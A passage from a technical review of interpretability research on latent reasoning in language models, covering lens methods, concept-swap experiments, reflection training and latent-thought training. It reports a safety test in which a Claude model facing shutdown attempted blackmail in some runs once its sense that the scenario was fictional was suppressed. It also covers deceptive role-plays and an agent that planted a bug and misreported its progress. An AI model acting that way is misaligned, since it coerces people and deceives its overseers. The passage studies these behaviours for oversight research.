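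A comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts for which the intermediate step was known in advance. The step never appeared in the prompt and was not the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered it more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though only by a modest margin on multi-step factual questions. The tuned lens did worst. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was Mars, the tuned lens already showed "red" at layer 38. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58.

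The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's next token, and on that test the order was reversed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. This is further evidence that agreement with the output is a poor measure of how well a lens reveals reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "a very useful tool", since it captures much of the same content in later layers and needs no preparation.

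### Swapping one concept for another

A concept that the lens shows could be a leftover that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the concept would change the model's answer. They gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states. For example, a state with 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector would now have 1 and 5, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

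Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap moved the matching new answer to first place 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to have used the concept "spider" before it had computed the answer, "8". Swapping intermediate steps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves. If the "spider" swap worked only because its vector contained a trace of "8", both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same depth.

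Researchers also tested whether the rest of the hidden state affected the model's answers as much as the part the lens can read, called the J-space part. For each intermediate concept, they built a vector without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the concept. They then split the vector into its J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder changed it on 28%, and on just 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. For these questions, the answer depended mostly on a small, readable part of the state.

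The results were weaker when the same swap was used for many different purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, while number words failed in all 48 at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for them may not line up with the number tokens. Either way, success with countries is not a good reason to trust readings of numbers, which matter most in the arithmetic puzzles that researchers use to study latent reasoning.

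Another experiment shows that the same word can be faithful for one task but not for another. The model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the model had to do next. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When the task was to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An overseer could not have told from the readings alone which answer depended on "Spanish".

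### Suppressing the J-space

Swapping tests one concept at a time. To see what the J-space does overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to say, to avoid blocking the answer.

On two-step factual questions, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero at the strongest setting, which covered the widest range of layers. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Among fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical, and finding an answer within a passage. It did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

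The tasks the model could still do well mostly need a short answer from a limited set of options, while many of the tasks it did worse on require longer writing, in which small errors can build up. That could explain part of the difference, but not the collapse in performance on two-step questions, which need only a word or two.

Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school arithmetic problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold the steps in the J-space if it writes them down. If they are right, the J-space holds some of what a chain of thought would otherwise contain, and reading the J-space becomes more useful as models write out less of their reasoning.

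The researchers also tried suppressing particular words in a safety test. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and fragments related to "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Nanda is more cautious about this result, because removing a direction also makes the model less likely to write the word. A model that never writes "this is a test" in its reasoning may act differently for that reason alone.

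### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Training can change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant that Anthropic made by training it further. In one message, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain was gone. While the assistant was still processing the message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point in the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

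If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, then training a model to say something in one situation could change how it thinks in similar situations where it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start on each one, and cut it off at a random turn.
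2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. They had the model write a reflection of two to four paragraphs, with the help of twenty principles from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles from the example and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

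The training rewarded only the words of the reflection, not the model's behavior in the task. In later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections.

In one test, the model received 27 long transcripts in which a software agent failed to find a bug, planted one itself and then had to report on its progress. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A second language model scored each answer from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

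After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readings taken before the model had written anything. To check whether these words mattered, the researchers removed the lens vectors for 176 such words in the bug test and 63 in the role-plays.

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
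| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the words undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the new content of the J-space probably caused the change in behaviour. The role-play result is weaker evidence, because removing the words undid about half of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive. Some of the damage was therefore unrelated to the new training.

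Nanda likes the technique but thinks its success is little evidence for the theory behind it, because other accounts of how language models work could also have led researchers to try it. Training on thousands of thoughtful paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest whether or not the model reasons in words. The removal experiment supports the narrower claim that the effect works through directions the lens can match to words.

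The method is a promising but unproven way to keep reasoning readable. It changed which words the lens found, but that is different from making a larger share of the model's reasoning visible. It could also make readings harder to interpret, since "honest" might appear only because training put it there, like the numbers in the pen-counting example. At least in the bug test, though, the removal result suggests that the new words had some effect on the model's behavior.

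### What the lens cannot show

Like plain vocabulary projection, the lens shows only fragments of concepts that take several tokens, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues extended it to about 12,700 whole words with the template lens. For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states just before it would produce that word. The template lens found long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes showed the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

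The vocabulary therefore limits what an overseer can see. Nanda and two of his students found an example in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readings when the model processed an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun or a line of verse without context. Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens made the model more likely to miss the joke. The finding is preliminary, but a model with an English vocabulary might run the same process without any token to reveal it.

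A reading is also only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has worked out that spiders have eight legs, or only that the three ideas are present. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They also don't know whether the first third of the network contains nothing the model could put into words, or contains something the lens can't decode. Barez and colleagues note that in the last layers the readings come to match the model's output and become uninformative.

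The lens can miss behaviour that has become automatic through training and no longer depends on the J-space, such as continuing a Spanish passage. This may be the most serious gap for oversight, because a habit of deceiving users could become automatic in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, then confirm them by other means.

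### Replications on other models

Nanda's team had an early copy of the paper and repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short passages to calculate the lens. The tests with misspelled words and with other languages worked. In the language test, the team could both read the concept and change the answer. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker than Claude.

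On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger effect. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Pairs such as France and Paris may be so closely related inside the model that changing one partly changes the other. The best evidence that the lens finds a separate intermediate step still comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

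There is some evidence that the Jacobian lens works on smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the lens, applied it to the 4-billion-parameter, 34-layer version of Google's open Gemma 3. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single example, and the tutorial did not test whether changing the word changed the output.

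Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a much fuller set of tests on two models that reuse their layers, Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) and Huginn (3.5 billion). They found readable concepts that affected the output in both models. Their results for Ouro support their conclusion that "states are readable exactly where training made them readable". Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of each run. A plain projection at the end of one of the first three runs matched the model's final prediction up to 92% of the time, but agreement was only 71% one layer before the end of the last run.

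A lens can make a state look empty when it is not. Ouro's lens, calculated with respect to the last layer, seemed to show only punctuation in the first three runs. Separate lenses, each calculated for the end of one run, showed meaningful words from the second run onwards.

A replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters, got much worse results for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two nearly tied at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. Increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 made little difference.

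This is weak evidence against the lens as a guide to reasoning, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. Wang and Reid give an example from Qwen 3.6 27B. A little over a third of the way through the network, the lens's top word matched the final prediction only 2% of the time, but the lens still recovered "Italy" for a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

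In the replication's other test, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. This is more of a problem because the lens includes future positions to capture what the model may say later. The calculation may be partly responsible. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage, where hidden states can take extreme values, improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer.

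GPT-2's size may matter too. The small version has only twelve layers, so it may perform few unstated intermediate steps for any lens to find. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves the Jacobian lens less to correct. The positive results with Gemma, Ouro and Huginn suggest that the Jacobian lens can work at a few billion parameters, but they come from different tests, so they don't show at what size it starts to help.

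No one has yet compared the Jacobian lens with plain vocabulary projection by giving GPT-2 questions that it can answer and whose intermediate steps are known, then counting how often each method finds those steps. Many experiments on latent reasoning use GPT-2 Small, including the one with the crosswords and sudokus. Until someone runs this comparison, researchers have no good reason to prefer the Jacobian lens on these models.

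## Do latent thoughts learned from written reasoning still decode into words?

Researchers have closely examined two methods that use written solutions to train models to reason in vectors. Coconut starts with solutions written as text and gradually removes the text. GPT-2 Small solved the crossword and sudoku problem after this training. CODI trains a model to write solutions and reason in vectors at the same time. When models trained with either method answer school arithmetic problems correctly, their latent thoughts usually decode into numbers from a correct solution. On logic puzzles, the models barely use their latent thoughts, so decoding them reveals little.

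Each latent thought comes from the last layer, so it avoids the format problem that the logit lens has with middle layers. But the software never samples a token from a thought, so nothing forces the thought to resemble a word.

### How Coconut removes the written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut. Each training problem comes with a gold trace, which is a reference solution broken into steps. The model first learns to write the whole trace. Then, stage by stage, latent thoughts take the place of the earliest remaining step. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step, so the crossword and sudoku problem would go through these stages:

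| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 1 | two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | six thoughts, answer 70 |

A last stage removes any steps left over in longer solutions.

The loss covers only the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that it rewards a thought only for helping the model predict what comes next, not for compressing the step it replaced. Still, there are good reasons to expect a number like 30 to appear when a thought is decoded. At stage 1, the model has to write "30 + 40 = 70" without having written 30 before, which is easier if a thought encodes that number. The model has also just learned, at stage 0, to write the first step at this position in the text. And GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a vector that scores highly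 for "30" as an output also points roughly toward the embedding of "30" when it returns as an input. Nobody has tested how much each of these contributes.

Coconut's accuracy depended on the written steps used in training. With the staged training, GPT-2 reached 34.1% on GSM8k, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it with only latent thoughts and final answers, it reached 14.4%, no better than the 16.5% of a model that answered immediately.

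### How CODI learns from its own written reasoning

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the stages by training one model on two tasks. As the teacher, the model learns to write the gold trace and then the answer. As the student, it gets the same question, produces six latent thoughts and then answers. A third term in the loss pulls the student's hidden states toward the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:".

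loss = α × teacher's text error + β × student's answer error + γ × gap

The gap is the difference between the teacher's and student's hidden states, averaged over all layers. If the teacher's state at one layer were A = (2, 0, 1) from the toy model and the student's were B = (1, 1, 1), the absolute differences would add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. This term changes only the student's side.

Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the gold reasoning traces so that the teacher couldn't copy the answer from it. They also added a small network that transforms each latent thought before the model takes it as the next input.

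The thoughts still decoded into the expected numbers, even though this loss doesn't compare thoughts with words. For problems that GPT-2 answered correctly, Shen and colleagues checked whether the intermediate results were among the five highest-scoring tokens decoded from the thoughts. The results matched the gold trace for 97.1% of problems with one intermediate step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

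In one comparison, they trained a student against a separate, finished teacher, without training the student to write solutions itself. Its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 27.1%, and its thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. Training the student to write solutions as well brought accuracy back to 42.2%. So it seems to matter for readability that the same weights learn to write the steps. The comparison isn't clean, though, because a model that does badly at a task may have no useful steps to decode.

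*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also trains GPT-2's thoughts against a teacher's internal representations of written steps, without using words as targets for the thoughts. In a problem about sheep, the second and fourth thoughts gave high probability to 80 and 160, the two intermediate results. These are selected examples, but they fit the pattern in CODI, where indirect supervision from text was enough for thoughts to decode into words.

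The decoded numbers may be only part of what a thought contains. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write only numbers like those they had decoded, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. It reached 34.0%, or 35.7% with the arithmetic operators included, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Either the thoughts contain useful information that the projection misses, or such terse solutions are harder to learn from.

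*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) averages small groups of consecutive latent thoughts and compares them with the hidden states of a similar model that writes out its steps. The two sets have a similar geometry, and a linear map can recover the written steps from the thoughts. The paper concludes that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process", but its evidence shows that they can be decoded, not that they are faithful.

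### On logic puzzles, the thoughts barely matter

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the broadest test of these two methods. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B on school arithmetic and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle might include the statements "Tom is a bompus", "Every bompus is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" among dozens of others, and the model has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus.

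Latent reasoning looked very strong on ProsQA, where GPT-2 Small scored 98.0% with Coconut, compared with 74.2% when it wrote out its steps and 76.0% when it answered immediately. Hao and colleagues had reported a similar advantage and explained it by superposition. When they made the model continue in words after one thought, the most likely category in one puzzle had a probability of only 33%. After two thoughts, the model gave 87% to a category on a different branch. They compared this to a breadth-first search, which follows every branch one step at a time.

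To test whether the thoughts were needed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-thought marker early, which forced the model to answer. On both sets of puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no thoughts at all. On average they needed between 0% and 4% of their thoughts before the answer stopped changing, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the leading candidate in the first thought was usually the model's final answer already, which is hard to square with a search in progress. (Small models trained from scratch may behave differently.)

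PrOntoQA doesn't require a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the category with the most categories below it solves every puzzle, and a model could identify that category by counting how often each name appears.

The latent models' advantage on these puzzles came from their training. They had learned from gold traces, while the models that answered immediately had seen only questions and answers. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, after latent thoughts or after written steps, so all three modes shared weights and training data. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's accuracy was exactly the same with and without latent thoughts, and CODI's differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

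On arithmetic, the same comparison gave these accuracies:

| Method and model | No reasoning | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

Written steps scored highest every time, and latent thoughts clearly beat no reasoning only for CODI on GPT-2 Small. Other researchers had made the same comparison in December 2025 with CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, using a different mix of training data. The model scored 36.7% without reasoning, 41.6% with latent thoughts and 42.1% with written steps. So it's unclear whether latent thoughts help Llama 3.2 1B when the training data is equal.

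The latent thoughts made no difference on the logic puzzles, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning only on arithmetic, and only in the models trained solely for latent reasoning. Those models depended on their thoughts and needed between 22.5% and 69% of them before the answer stopped changing.

### Searching the thoughts for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected each thought onto the vocabulary, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens and searched backwards from the answer for a gold trace. In the crossword and sudoku problem, the search goes like this:

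1. The answer is 70, and the last step of the gold trace is 30 + 40 = 70. The search needs 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and finds 40 in the fifth hidden state and 30 in the second.
2. The step that produces 40 is 5 × 8. Both 5 and 8 have to appear before the fifth state, and they do, in the fourth.
3. The step that produces 30 is 10 × 3. Both numbers appear in the first state, so the trace is complete.

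Coconut on GPT-2 Small was the easiest model to read. The search found the original gold trace for 54% of its correct answers, and 65% when other valid solutions counted too. A model can use numbers directly from the question without copying them into a thought, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also ran a looser search that takes those numbers as given, which raised the figure to 93%.

For the other three models, the looser search found a trace for 65% to 71% of correct answers, but the stricter one did so for only 8% to 17%. Their thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends over 30 days. The solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75. With CODI on GPT-2 Small, 60 ranked first in the first state and 15 ranked first in the third, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe did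 not find the numbers from the question in the thoughts. This fits Shen and colleagues' observation that CODI often attended to the relevant numbers in the question as it computed a result.

The looser search is a much weaker test of the thoughts. When the model has correctly answered a two-step problem, only the intermediate result is left to find. An overseer would see that the model had reached 60, but would have to guess whether it multiplied 2 by 30 or got there some other way. With both methods, the thoughts usually don't show the operators.

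Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for chance matches by searching for the solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists of ten tokens don't match just any solution. A harder test would search for wrong calculations that use the same problem's numbers, since the numbers in an unrelated problem can be quite different.

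The search found less in longer solutions. With question numbers allowed, the share for Coconut on GPT-2 Small fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five, and for CODI on the same model from 85% to 20%. Some of these failures come from the search itself, because its list of solutions omits some valid ones. In one problem, the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46, but the model's thoughts suggest that it added all three numbers at once, which was not on the list.

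For wrong answers, the search found a correct solution only 24% to 36% of the time. The readings can still help explain the error. In one problem, Bailey has some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so Bailey started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered 140, and its thoughts showed 40, then 100 and 140, which suggests that the model added 40 instead of subtracting it.

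### Reading thoughts without a known solution

An overseer usually has no gold trace to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method builds a candidate solution from the thoughts themselves, and then edits the question to test each step:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a thought as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question, earlier results and nearby thoughts.
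3. Change one number in the question, run the model again and check whether the reading changes as the calculation predicts. Do this three times for each calculation.
4. Start from the answer and link the steps together.

One of their examples concerns Ali, who has 22 medals, and Izzy, who has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. With CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, the third hidden state showed 17. That could be 22 − 5, or it could be 5 + 22 − 10. The edits separate the two:

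| Edit to the question | New reading | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 17 | 7 |

The later steps were 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which is the right answer.

For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, this method found and verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three tests, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The wrong explanation of 17 passes one test in the table, so the 93% figure probably includes some false solutions. A true step can also fail, because an edit can lead the model to make a mistake or solve the problem in a different order. The figures come from only 460 test problems, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe chose because every number was different and fitted in a single token.

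Coconut scored up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama 3.2 1B than on GPT-2 Small, while CODI's scores differed by at most 8 points. The method also verified far fewer solutions when the answer was wrong, with a drop of up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2 Small. A missing solution could therefore be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

The method works because a given thought tends to serve the same purpose in similar problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that tests of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B in December 2025 had already shown this regularity in three-step problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits another 2. The third thought held 8, the size of the team after the first round, and the fifth held 16, the number of new recruits in the second. The same two positions held the intermediate results across a thousand problems built from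 20 templates, including many that the model got wrong. The other thoughts mostly decoded into unrelated tokens with low probabilities.

Editing the question shows that a thought tracks a particular calculation, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the answer may not use the result. The December 2025 experiments went further by overwriting thoughts, and the answers sometimes changed to match the new ones.

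### Models that loop without copying written steps

Looped models offer a comparison, because their developers do not usually train the loops to imitate a written solution. One such model, Huginn, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it runs many times, and two closing layers called the coda. Its developers trained it to predict text and measured the error only after the coda.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and made it answer without writing any steps. They read its hidden states with the plain logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through the model's closing layers (the coda). The two lenses often decoded the same state differently. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first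 layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to work as input to both the next loop and the coda.

They then checked whether intermediate results appeared before final ones. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked step by step should show 6 before 7. Across 67 such problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final results rose through the rankings together in the early loops, and the final result usually ranked higher. This is some evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning, but there may have been little such reasoning to find, since Huginn solved under 5% of GSM8k problems without written steps, however many loops it ran. With written steps, it solved 25% to 38%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

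A 30-hour student project, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, also got readable results from Huginn only after adding the coda layers. As the model worked on 732 + 359, the decoded third digit of the answer changed from 0 to the correct 9 at the 23rd of 32 loops. In this example, the loops were improving a guess about one token rather than working through a series of steps.

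The same seems true of looped models more widely. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read eight of them loop by loop, using each model's own output layers. In most of the models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answer had settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only a third had settled by then, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Harder maths problems made almost no difference. These models were writing out their answers as they went, so the text could carry the reasoning and the loops only had to choose the next token.

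Some of the apparent gaps in Huginn may come from the reading method, as they did in Ouro. Wang and Reid found concepts in Huginn only when they calculated the Jacobian lens for a point no more than about two loops ahead. In Ouro, the concept "Italy" was present in two neighbouring loops, but a lens calculated from one to the other did not show it. Wang and Reid think Ouro turns its conclusions into a word-like format at the end of each loop and then encodes them again in the next. Lu and colleagues did not have these lenses, so their results don't rule out readable steps in Huginn.

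### Is readability inherited from text?

These results suggest that latent thoughts decode into words because the model learned its reasoning from words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility and warn that latent reasoning learned in other ways may be harder to read.

The latent thoughts appear to contain what the training text contained. Shen and colleagues removed the last step from CODI's gold traces, and in the yogurt, medal and team problems CODI's thoughts contained the intermediate results but not the final answer. Coconut's traces included the last step, and in the crossword and sudoku problem its last hidden state before the answer showed the final answer, 70. The two methods also differ in other ways, which might explain the difference.

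But models can also develop readable states without training on written steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained three-layer looped models on the final answers to chains of simple operations. In one task, the model starts at an entity in a network and follows a list of relations from one entity to the next. One of their two designs kept the current entity at a fixed position and updated it with each loop. Applying the logit lens there gave the correct entity every time, even on chains longer than any in training.

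Training on final answers may have had the same effect here as training on written steps. An entity halfway along a long chain is the final answer to a shorter one, and the number of loops in this design grew with the length of the chain. Training on short chains would therefore teach the model to put such entities in a readable form after a few loops. School arithmetic has some of this structure, since 30 can be an intermediate result in one problem and the answer to another, but the pattern is much less regular.

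Other tasks in the same study gave less readable states. One was to update a number repeatedly by the rule

new number = (old number × multiplier + 1) mod M

where "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. If M is 50 and the next multiplier is 25, then 3 and 7 both lead to 26. The model has no reason to keep them apart, because it only needs to know whether the old number is odd or even. Liang and colleagues found that models could solve such problems while most of the early intermediate numbers were hard to decode. When M was 11, a prime number, this shortcut was not available, and the model that solved the task showed a much more complete sequence. So a model may drop the steps a person would expect if the task allows it, and "odd" might be all there is to read.

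A state can also stay readable when the model can hardly use it any more. In Liang and colleagues' other design, an early entity was still decodable 97% of the time after extra loops, but the model's score for the correct next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038.

Training on gold traces doesn't guarantee readable thoughts either. Coconut's thoughts were much harder to read on Llama 3.2 1B than on GPT-2 Small, though both models learned from the same arithmetic solutions. Model size alone may not explain the gap, since CODI showed no such drop. Coconut on Llama also used one thought per step instead of two, trained for fewer passes through the data and depended less on its thoughts.

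No existing comparison separates the effect of text from the effects of size and task. GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B learned from written solutions to arithmetic problems, Huginn is larger and learned from general text, and Liang and colleagues' models are tiny and solve symbolic puzzles. A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on one task, with the same number of latent thoughts:

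- One copy learns from ordinary gold traces.
- Another learns from gold traces in a fixed code, in which "dog" always stands for 30, while the questions and answers keep their normal numbers.
- The last copy learns from final answers alone.

If the words in the thoughts come from the training text, the second copy's thoughts should decode to "dog" where the first's decode to "30", and the third's should be hard to read. If the third's also decode to "30", training on answers alone is enough to make the thoughts readable. The three copies would have to be about equally accurate, which rules out Coconut on GSM8k, where training on answers alone failed. Chains like those of Liang and colleagues would be a better starting point, because models can learn them without seeing any steps. Repeating the experiment with larger models and other tasks would show how much size and task matter.

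## Does building latent thoughts from word embeddings keep them readable?

Coconut and CODI don't require latent thoughts to resemble words. A developer can add this constraint by building each thought as a weighted average of token embeddings, which gives an overseer a list of words and weights to read. In models that have only learned to reason in ordinary text, the list is easy to read because one word usually dominates it and the model processes the thought as if it were that word. Training can make a model put more information into each thought, but in one model trained this way, the highest-weighted words no longer made sense to people.

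### How Soft Thinking works

A soft token is an average of token embeddings, with the model's own probabilities as the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, introduced a way to reason with soft tokens that needs no training. While the model reasons, the software does not draw a token. Instead, it computes

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

and feeds s back in as the next input. Here e_i is the embedding of token i, p_i is the probability the model gives that token, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In practice, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 10 or 15 likeliest tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the likeliest token, the model goes back to drawing tokens and writes its answer.

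Suppose the toy model from the first section uses the same vectors for input and output. Its two hidden states would give these soft tokens:

| Hidden state | thirty | forty | plus | dog | Soft token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0, 1) | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | (1.96, 0.04, 1.00) |
| B = (1, 1, 1) | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | (0.99, 0.99, 0.99) |

The first soft token is almost the same as the embedding of "thirty", which is (2, 0, 1). The second is halfway between the embeddings of "thirty" and "forty".

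Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft token lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Suppose a model gives "thirty" 60% and "forty" 40%, and would answer 70 with 90% probability after "thirty" and 10% after "forty". The average probability of answering 70 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, compared with 90% if the model followed only the more probable word. Zhang and colleagues treat a single pass with the soft token as an approximation to this average. It is exact only if the model's output changes linearly as its input moves from one embedding to the other.

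On four maths and science benchmarks, Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its correct solutions by 11.6%. The reasoning was also readable. For 43 × 34, the top words from each step formed an ordinary English solution, which added 172 and 1,290 to get 1,462. Nearly all the weight was on one token during calculations, but it was more spread out when the model was choosing what to do next, such as whether to multiply by 4 or by 30 first.

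Models never see mixtures in training, and long runs of them can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the reasoning early if the model has been very confident for many steps in a row. The weights in the mixture also affect accuracy. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with Soft Thinking but 6.7% with a plain average of the five most likely embeddings. It solved none of the problems when the software fed back raw hidden states, as in Coconut but without Coconut's training.

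### What the constraint rules out

Researchers sometimes define the constraint too loosely. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) define a latent thought as a vector in the linear span of the token embeddings, which includes every weighted sum of them, with positive or negative weights of any size. One of their models, Llama 3.2 1B, has 128,256 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. If 2,048 of those embeddings are linearly independent, their weighted sums include every possible vector of that length. The definition then allows any vector, including the raw hidden states that Deng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

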